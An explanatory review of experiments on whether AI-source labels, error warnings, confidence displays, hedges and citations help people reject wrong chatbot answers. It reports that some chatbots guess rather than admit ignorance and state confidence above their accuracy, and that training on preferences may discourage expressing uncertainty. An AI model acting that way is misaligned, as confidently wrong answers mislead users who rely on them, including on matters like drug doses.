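A label protects people from a chatbot's mistakes only if it makes them reject wrong answers more readily than right ones. To test this, an experiment must vary both the label and whether the text is true, and few do. Those few provide little evidence that AI labels help. General warnings about errors have had mixed results and seem to work best for people who already know enough to spot a mistake.

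### Why the same notice on every answer cannot sort them

Suppose a chatbot is right on a share *p* of questions and a person accepts a share *a* of its answers. When they reject an answer, they use a fallback, such as their own judgement or a web search, which is right a share *q* of the time. If they accept right and wrong answers equally often, then:

overall accuracy = ap + (1 − a)q

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a person's own judgement is right 60% of the time, a person who accepts 90% of the chatbot's answers will be right 78% of the time overall. If a label makes them accept only 70%, their accuracy falls to 74%, because they lose more right answers from the chatbot than they gain from their own judgement. If their own judgement is right 90% of the time, the same drop in acceptance raises their accuracy from 81% to 83%.

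The formula is a weighted average of *p* and *q*, so changing *a* can't raise accuracy above the higher of the two. Blanket distrust helps when the fallback is more reliable than the chatbot and hurts when it is less reliable, and people can't tell from an AI label which is the case.

A signal that differs from answer to answer can help more than a label that appears on every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a tool flags 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A person who rejects only the flagged answers keeps 70 right ones and 5 wrong ones. If they answer the other 25 questions another way and get 60% right, they end up with 85 right answers out of 100. Rejecting 25 answers at random would give them 75 on average.

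| Chatbot right 80% of the time, fallback 60% | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Notice causes blanket distrust | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Notice prompts successful checking | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| Person rejects only flagged answers | 88% | 25% | 85% |

The third row is the main exception to the argument against labels. A notice that is the same on every answer can still help if it prompts people to check and they find some of the errors, but they need knowledge or a reliable source to tell which answers are wrong.

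The flagging example assumes that the fallback is as accurate on flagged questions as on any others. That is often too optimistic, since questions that a chatbot gets wrong may also be hard for a person. Only 10 of the 25 flagged answers are right, so rejecting them improves overall accuracy only if the fallback is right on more than 40% of those questions. If it is right on only 30%, overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, slightly worse than accepting everything. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the effort of checking. Someone asking about a drug dose might sensibly reject several right answers to avoid one dangerous error.

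Sometimes people would do better to ignore the AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with Step 3.5 Flash, a model researchers chose because it usually got their questions wrong. Without AI, accuracy was 27%, and 44% of people were willing to admit they did not know. With it, accuracy fell to 9%, and the share willing to admit ignorance fell to 3%. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy only to 16%. A label could hardly have corrected this, because the participants had asked the AI themselves and knew the answers came from it.

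### How often chatbots guess

The right amount of distrust depends on the chatbot. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, when current models cannot answer a factual question correctly, some give a wrong answer more than half the time instead of replying that they don't know, while others do so far less often.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how many questions it can answer correctly and how often it guesses on the rest. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 60% of the other 400 and gets those 240 wrong, so 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. The other guesses on 5% and gets those 20 wrong, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. Both would carry the same AI label, but someone with another source that is right 80% of the time would gain by distrusting the first model and lose by distrusting the second.

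How often a model guesses is only a rough guide to how often it is confidently wrong, since it may hedge a guess, and everyday questions may well be easier than those in the test. Accuracy in a test can also differ from accuracy in use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to the public, describes a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 people. The chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people using them did so in under 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of a chatbot's accuracy can therefore be lost during the conversation, and a label that changed how much people trusted the final answer would not recover it.

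### Experiments that vary both the label and the truth

In five experiments, people saw both sound and unsound material under different source labels. An AI label did not make people better at telling the two apart in any of them. Two of the five had no group or set of texts without a label, so they can only compare an AI label with a human one.

In 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw a version by ChatGPT. Half the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by about 2.7 percentage points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and it occurred even when a journalist had written the headline.

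The researchers also tried labeling the false headlines "False", which requires someone to check them first. This label lowered ratings by 9.3 percentage points. Without any labels, people rated the true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than the false ones on a six-point scale. The AI label left that gap roughly unchanged. The "False" label widened it to about 1.9 points, since it lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no detectable effect on true ones.

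A second experiment by Altay and Gilardi, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no detectable effect on those told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. A clearer label can therefore keep readers from judging accurate articles too harshly, but it doesn't help them reject inaccurate ones any more than a vaguer one does.

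Labels did more harm in an experiment in China, where they made true posts less believable and false posts more believable. Between March and May 2024, 433 people each rated eight science posts on food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, basing the four true posts on articles debunking rumours and the four false ones on the rumours themselves. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying its content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and the drop was larger among people with more negative attitudes to AI.

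The researchers suggest that readers see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as poor at explaining things, which makes a true claim less believable. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their judgement in general. The researchers had chosen false posts that an earlier group had rated between 1.5 and 2.5 on average, and true posts rated above 3.5. Less certain readers would rate both kinds nearer the middle, which would produce the same pattern.

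Eight posts on two subjects are too few to show how labels affect science writing in general. Participants also knew in advance that some posts were wrong, and rated each with a single question. The rise for false posts does not match what Altay and Gilardi found, so the study needs repeating before anyone concludes that labels make misinformation more convincing. The fall for true posts is easier to accept because it is about the size of the penalty Wang and colleagues found for a labelled news article.

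People were also no better at spotting bad investment advice when it came from AI. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment in which Canadians divided an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash. They received a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. Some suggestions suited the person's circumstances, while others were plainly unsuitable, such as putting 75% into shares for a cautious investor. The main analysis covered 4,834 people.

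People's choices were 74% closer to the sound suggestions than to the unsound ones, on a measure based on squared differences. This overstates how well they judged the advice, because people who received no suggestion also made choices closer to the sound ones. Bad advice still had some influence. With no suggestion, cautious investors put 35% into shares. They put in 28% when the suggestion was a sensible 20%, and 45% when it was an unsound 75%. The commission found no significant evidence that the source changed the difference in how people treated good and bad suggestions.

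The commission's comparison of sound and unsound advice has a weakness because the two groups came from different rounds. In the first round, the unsound suggestions included holding 20% in cash, which was about what people chose anyway, so people followed the unsound advice more closely than the sound advice. About three months later, the commission repeated the unsound suggestions with 5% in cash and compared the results with those for the sound suggestions from the first round. In the final analysis, people were therefore randomly assigned to a source, but not to sound or unsound advice. The commission reports that the two samples were similar and that the markets did not change dramatically between rounds.

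For medical answers, the source label seems to have affected trust only when the answers were accurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 100 people each rate ten answers to patients' questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from GPT-3, a much older model, whose answers physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. Each participant was randomly told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's than when they were labeled as an AI's, but the label made no detectable difference to their trust in the inaccurate ones.

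Taken at face value, this means that an honest AI label makes people trust good advice somewhat less without making bad advice any less persuasive. But only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers. Some of those answers were also doubtful rather than plainly wrong, since the physicians could rate an answer "maybe" accurate.

An earlier experiment by Shekar and colleagues suggests why a label would be unlikely to help people reject wrong medical answers. Without any labels, 96 people judged 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones to be valid. They were also almost as inclined to follow the inaccurate advice (3.85 out of 5) as the accurate advice (4.00). Even if a label had made these readers more careful, they would have had little medical knowledge to help them spot the errors.

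Bad reasoning should be easier to catch than a wrong fact, because readers can judge an argument without looking anything up. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues gave 505 Americans a brief introduction to logical fallacies, then showed them 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels at all.

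| Source label | Perceived logic of flawed comments (out of 5) | Trust in the commenter (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Ratings of the sound comments averaged about 3.8 under every label. Again, people who saw the AI label recognised poor reasoning about as well as people who saw no label. People did worse under the labels that put a human first, where the gap between their ratings of sound and flawed comments shrank from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, and Nahar and colleagues think these people relied on the source instead of examining the argument.

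A difference of nearly a full point is far larger than most effects of source labels, so later experiments may find a smaller one. If even part of it is real, it is a reason not to use a "human-made" label like the one Pawelczyk and colleagues propose, because it might reassure readers about who wrote a text and make them less careful about whether the text makes sense.

### General warnings about errors

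Unlike an AI label, a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is about accuracy. But the warning appears on correct and incorrect answers alike, so it can help people tell them apart only by making them check more carefully.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a label can help people reject wrong answers. They showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were correct, a third contained a subtle fabrication and a third a glaring one. For example, where a correct answer described something as white, the subtle version gave it a "pale violet hue" and the glaring version called it neon green. About half the participants saw this notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

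| Average perceived accuracy (out of 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly wrong answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaringly wrong answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered people's belief in wrong answers without changing their belief in correct ones, which is what lawmakers hope labels will do. People rated 32% of subtly wrong answers as inaccurate with the warning, up from 25% without it, and 57% of glaringly wrong answers, up from 48%. Even with a warning beside every answer, they failed to rate about two thirds of the subtly wrong ones as inaccurate. People who were warned disliked wrong answers more often but were no less likely to share them.

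The study's conditions made it easier for the warning to help. Two thirds of the answers were wrong, so doubting an answer was usually right, and the researchers asked people to judge accuracy rather than complete a task. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants may have been better than the general public at telling truth from falsehood, and that extra motivation does not help people who lack the knowledge to find an error.

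A short lesson had a worse result in an experiment with 36 Estonian high school students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave the students eight maths puzzles, each with an answer and working from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

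Students who had the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant. Students without the lesson accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the lesson group did so by only about 14 points. These figures are imprecise because there were so few students, but they look more like blanket distrust than better judgement.

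Students who rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong answers usually did not find the right one either. They chose from four other options and were right in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two of the four puzzles accounted for 19 of the 22 correct choices. The flagging example above has this weakness because the puzzles ChatGPT got wrong were also hard for the students. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so taking longer did not by itself improve their choices.

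The puzzles may explain much of why the results differ from those of the experiment with fabricated answers. A reader may know at once that something is not neon green, but can usually find a mistake in a maths solution only by solving the problem. A few minutes of reading about chatbots doesn't teach anyone to solve it. Other kinds of teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching students about AI helped them better regulate their use of a language model in a science task.

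Telling people to be sceptical of each piece of advice did not help in two image-sorting tasks. In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), participants classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, with advice that became less accurate partway through. According to Paderborn University's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice, and performance tended to be slightly worse with it. People did notice the errors for themselves and trusted the advice less as it deteriorated, and their trust did not fully return when it improved.

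In another sorting task, a warning at first barely reduced the errors people made with faulty AI advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes participants classifying samples of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People working alone misclassified 4% of those samples. With the AI, the figure was 35% without a warning and 32% with one. Participants could have ignored the advice and classified nearly all of these samples correctly by eye.

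The warning seems to have had a more lasting benefit. In the second phase of the experiment, people who had received it misclassified 15% of the same type of sample, while those who had not received it misclassified 24%. The warning may therefore have stopped some people from adopting the AI's mistake as their own rule. People who received the warning still used good advice. On another type of sample, where the AI was right, both groups with the AI had error rates of at most 5% in the first phase, compared with 13% for people working alone.

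Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. They cite a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students relied on ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer on answers to reasoning and estimation problems.

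According to the review, a warning works only if people suspect that an answer could be wrong, check it successfully, and then change what they do. Most experiments record only the last step, so when a warning fails, researchers often cannot tell at which step it failed. In the puzzle experiment, the problem was probably checking, since students who had read about ChatGPT's limits rejected more answers but chose the wrong ones to reject. Kıyak's medical students had probably seen the notice many times before, so it may not have made them suspicious.

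Warnings also do not reliably make professionals check. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a public database had recorded 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Some mistakes therefore get through even in a profession where courts have punished people for them, though we can't tell from this count how many lawyers read the warnings and caught the errors.

### Notices that say where the errors are

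More specific warnings look more promising, because people can use them to decide which answers to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI system tends to fail. Across three tasks, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Puppart and Aru cite a similar result from Chiang and Yin (2021), who found that people overrelied on an AI less after reading a short explanation that it performs worse on unfamiliar data.

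Broader research on misinformation has similar findings. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by the IPIE, a scientific panel, of 60 results from 33,801 participants. Labels on AI-generated misinformation modestly reduced its credibility on average, but the effects varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Giving people correct information before they saw the false claim worked more consistently. The lower credibility of false content is also weak evidence that labels help, because Altay and Gilardi found a similar fall for true headlines.

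To write a specific warning, someone has to know in advance where a system fails. A company can test its chatbot on its own refund policy and warn customers about the questions it gets wrong, though correcting the answers would usually be better. Failures are harder to predict for a general chatbot, which takes questions on almost anything and whose weak points can change with each new model. A warning that was accurate for last year's model could make people doubt correct answers from the current one.

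## Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display shows how sure the system is of a particular answer. Unlike an AI label or a general warning, it can change from one reply to the next, so in principle it can get people to rely less on doubtful answers without making them distrust sound ones. For that to work, the confidence shown has to be lower when the answer is wrong, and readers have to notice the difference and have a better way to find the answer.

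### Where the estimate comes from

The simplest way to show confidence is a hedge in the reply itself, such as "I'm not sure, but". Other designs put a percentage or the words "high confidence" under the reply, or highlight the words with the lowest confidence scores. All of these need an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which developers can get in several ways.

One way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answer is to use word probabilities. The model writes by giving each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability and then choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For short open answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability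 of "true" as the measure of confidence.

Word probabilities can mislead in longer text, where a word may have a low probability only because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that these probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C becomes very probable, however poor the reasoning was.

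Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) favour this method because it works with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose word probabilities outsiders often cannot see. They acknowledge that the number may partly reflect how the request was worded.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers match. Running the model repeatedly takes more computation, and a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

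It isn't settled which method is best. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which word probabilities were more accurate than stated percentages. Michael and colleagues compared the two on three models and found them about equally good, with stated percentages often slightly ahead.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70 should be right. If only 50 are right, the system is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident.

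A confidence display can be well calibrated and still not help users find mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right and marks every answer as 70% sure. It is perfectly calibrated, but its display is no better than a general warning at showing which answers to doubt. A second chatbot also gets 70 right, but marks 60 answers as 90% sure, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers as 40% sure, of which 16 are right. It is just as well calibrated, and its display shows users which answers are more likely to be wrong.

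The Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use, takes both qualities into account. For each answer it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so confident errors are expensive. A lower average is better, and the best strategy is to report the true probability.

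### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Language models' stated confidence has, on average, been higher than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on several sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time.

Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then gave the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, the models gave a probability of 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough. A confidence display with this fault is least reliable on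 hard questions, where people most need it.

The models that reasoned before answering did much better on this test. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%. For the other models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%.

Newer models vary widely in calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been in a particular place on a particular day could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average Brier score, 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newer models at the time, so calibration does not necessarily improve with each release.

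In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and state how sure they were. The task is hard, so one might expect a lot of overconfidence.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Wrong at 80% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
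| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

The last column gives confident errors as a share of all answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about equally often, but Carbon made nearly eight times as many confident errors. "80% sure" can apparently mean different things from different chatbots, and users can't easily find out what it means from theirs.

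Models with nearly the same stated confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. In a harder test that required combining facts from several financial documents, Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. Displaying that confidence could not help people tell which answers to doubt. However, this test had only 41 questions, and several of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader scored the answers.

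### What readers take "confidence" to mean

Even an accurate percentage can mislead people who misunderstand it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment on "factuality indicators". These include confidence displays and source indicators, which show that a reply draws on particular websites or documents.

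The researchers first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence level would mean. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

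These differences affect whether people check an answer. Someone who reads "85%" as the chance of being right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who thinks the system has already verified the answer has little reason to look further. The group of eight young people was too small to show how common each reading is, but the confusion did appear in it.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Nearly 95% reported checking chatbot answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

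In the experiment, each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the replies were wrong, some dangerously so. The wrong reply about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

Some people saw only the reply. Others also saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers set the confidence level independently of whether the reply was right, so a wrong reply could come with high confidence and a right one with low.

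| Average perceived accuracy (out of 5) | |
|---|---|
| Reply was right | 3.77 |
| Reply was wrong | 3.62 |
| Display showed high confidence | 3.77 |
| Display showed low confidence | 3.62 |

These averages cover everyone who saw a confidence display. The confidence level shown changed people's judgement about as much as whether the reply was right, and both effects were small. High confidence had no detectably different effect on right and wrong replies, so it made a wrong dose more believable in much the same way as a right one.

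The kind of indicator made little difference. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 3.66 for the percentage and the bubble to 3.79 for source icons alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, so the indicators people ask for may not be the ones that reassure them. People who saw source icons with a confidence sentence felt best equipped to judge the reply, but they scored only 0.16 points higher than people who saw the bubble.

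The researchers then told participants whether the reply was right and asked again about trust and their overall impression of the chatbot. This time, the ratings didn't differ between indicators. Among people who had seen a confidence display, learning that the reply was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points on average, and learning that it was right raised trust by 0.45. The displays could still be useful to people who don't yet know whether a reply is right. People using a chatbot at home usually aren't told, so they often act on their first impression.

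Trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one, averaged over right and wrong replies. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge confident errors harshly. Part of the difference may be that people who saw high confidence had more trust to lose. Either way, the difference is much smaller than the interviews suggested. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" at a confident error and to probably give up AI altogether.

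Participants had no decision to make, could not click on the sources and saw only one reply. The experiment therefore measured opinions rather than reliance.

### Hedging in words

Earlier experiments tested whether hedges change what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies adapted from Microsoft's search chatbot, and half of those replies were wrong. In one group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

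| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but chance could explain them. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results do not establish that first-person wording works better.

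The hedges helped even though the researchers had added them at random to both right and wrong replies. They probably helped for the same reason that blanket distrust helps when a chatbot is often wrong and people have a better source, in this case the web. With first-person hedges, people searched the web on 34% of the questions with hedged replies and 23% of the others.

Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges that vary with the model's actual confidence. Their 301 participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that the model's answers were right. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

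People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' word probabilities would favor the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations left out.

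Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so an answer's length can act as an unintended display of confidence.

Other participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their confidence closely followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose the cutoffs between the three phrases afterwards to fit the data, though they report that the results did not depend much on the exact cutoffs.

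Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but not the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, when participants overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Few participants had any specialist knowledge to help them, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web.

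Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the chatbots of the time rarely expressed uncertainty without being asked, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked them to say how confident they were, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the answers whether or not the chatbots expressed certainty, so people may take a plain statement as a confident one.

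Training may be part of the cause. Developers often adjust chatbots based on which replies people prefer, and Zhou and colleagues found that the people choosing are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Users may react the same way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so a company that adds honest hedges could lose customers to competitors that leave them out.

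### Highlighted words, a disclaimer and a missing answer

Highlighting could be more precise than a single percentage because it can mark the doubtful part of a long reply. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared highlighting with two other ways of making people more careful. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They could earn a bonus for good answers.

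One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group's advice always ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A fourth group saw advice that supported an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

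The figures for the logic questions cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Logic questions | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to accept less of the correct advice, but these drops were not statistically significant. With highlighting in particular, people seem mostly to have trusted all the advice less, whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the acceptance rate for correct advice divided by the rate for incorrect advice.

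Surprisingly, a notice with no information about the particular answer did best. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, which they could check themselves on a logic question. But the result comes from only two questions, none of the changes significantly affected how many people reached the right answer, and the effect may fade as people get used to the disclaimer.

In the jar task, nothing improved appropriate reliance. Highlighting reduced the share of people who adopted good estimates in full from 47% to 30%. When the advice left out the final calculation, people resisted bad advice more often, but many also ignored good advice, perhaps because doing the sum didn't seem worth the effort.

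On the logic questions, people's confidence in their own answers rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

The highlighting may have failed because it was based on word probabilities, which partly reflect choices of phrasing. The researchers also did not tell participants how they decided which words were uncertain. They produced both right and wrong advice on purpose for the experiment, so the highlights may not have matched those on a chatbot's genuine mistakes.

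Other kinds of highlighting have done better. Warren and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers finished tasks faster when the system highlighted the code they were most likely to need to edit. They also cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which answers were easier to check and trust increased when phrases were highlighted according to how factual they were.

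### When the system is sure and wrong

A confidence display doesn't warn people about errors the system is sure of. It makes these wrong answers look more reliable, so someone who might otherwise have looked the answer up may decide not to.

Better calibration makes such errors rarer but cannot remove them. If a perfectly calibrated chatbot gives 1,000 answers that it marks as 95% sure, about 50 of them will be wrong, and the display won't show which ones. People who learn that "95% sure" is nearly always right will check these answers less. This is sensible on average, but it makes them more likely to miss the remaining errors.

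Warren and colleagues suggest erring on the side of low confidence, since people usually see following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice. That is probably right for a drug dose. But a display that often shows low confidence on correct answers becomes more like a general warning.

The system can also show no percentage when it is fairly sure and add a hedge only when it is not. This avoids an explicit endorsement, though readers could still take a missing hedge as a sign of certainty. Kim and colleagues' results show little sign of this. People who saw first-person hedges on some replies agreed with the unhedged ones about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people who saw no hedges.

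A percentage also gives people nothing to check the answer against. Many of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted sources alongside it so they could see what the confidence was based on. In their survey, searching online for more information and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common.

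## Showing where the answer comes from

Many chatbots and AI search engines list the web pages behind an answer. Unlike an AI label, which looks the same on every answer, these citations let readers check a particular answer and reject it if the source contradicts it. But most readers do not open the pages, and some take the links themselves as a sign that the answer is well founded, which can make a wrong answer more convincing.

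In one experiment, links to good sources made people follow fewer wrong answers, though they still followed most of them. In two others, links slightly raised trust, and people seldom noticed when a link was bad.

### What it takes for a citation to catch an error

A citation can expose a wrong answer only if the link leads to a real page, the reader opens it, the page is correct on the point, and the reader notices the conflict.

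Readers catch an error through a citation only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of links work, 80% of the pages settle the question, and readers who open a page notice a conflict 70% of the time. If readers open sources for 10% of answers, they will catch about 5% of the errors, and they would catch only 10% even if every other step always succeeded. If they open sources for 60% of answers, they will catch about 32%.

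Citations in early AI search products did not always support the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, collected Google's AI-written answers to nine questions in January 2024 and found errors in two. One, about fighting inflation, recommended measures against deflation and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. The other, about vaccines, said a booster was recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the page it cited gave a much wider range. In both cases, a reader who opened the source could have caught the mistake.

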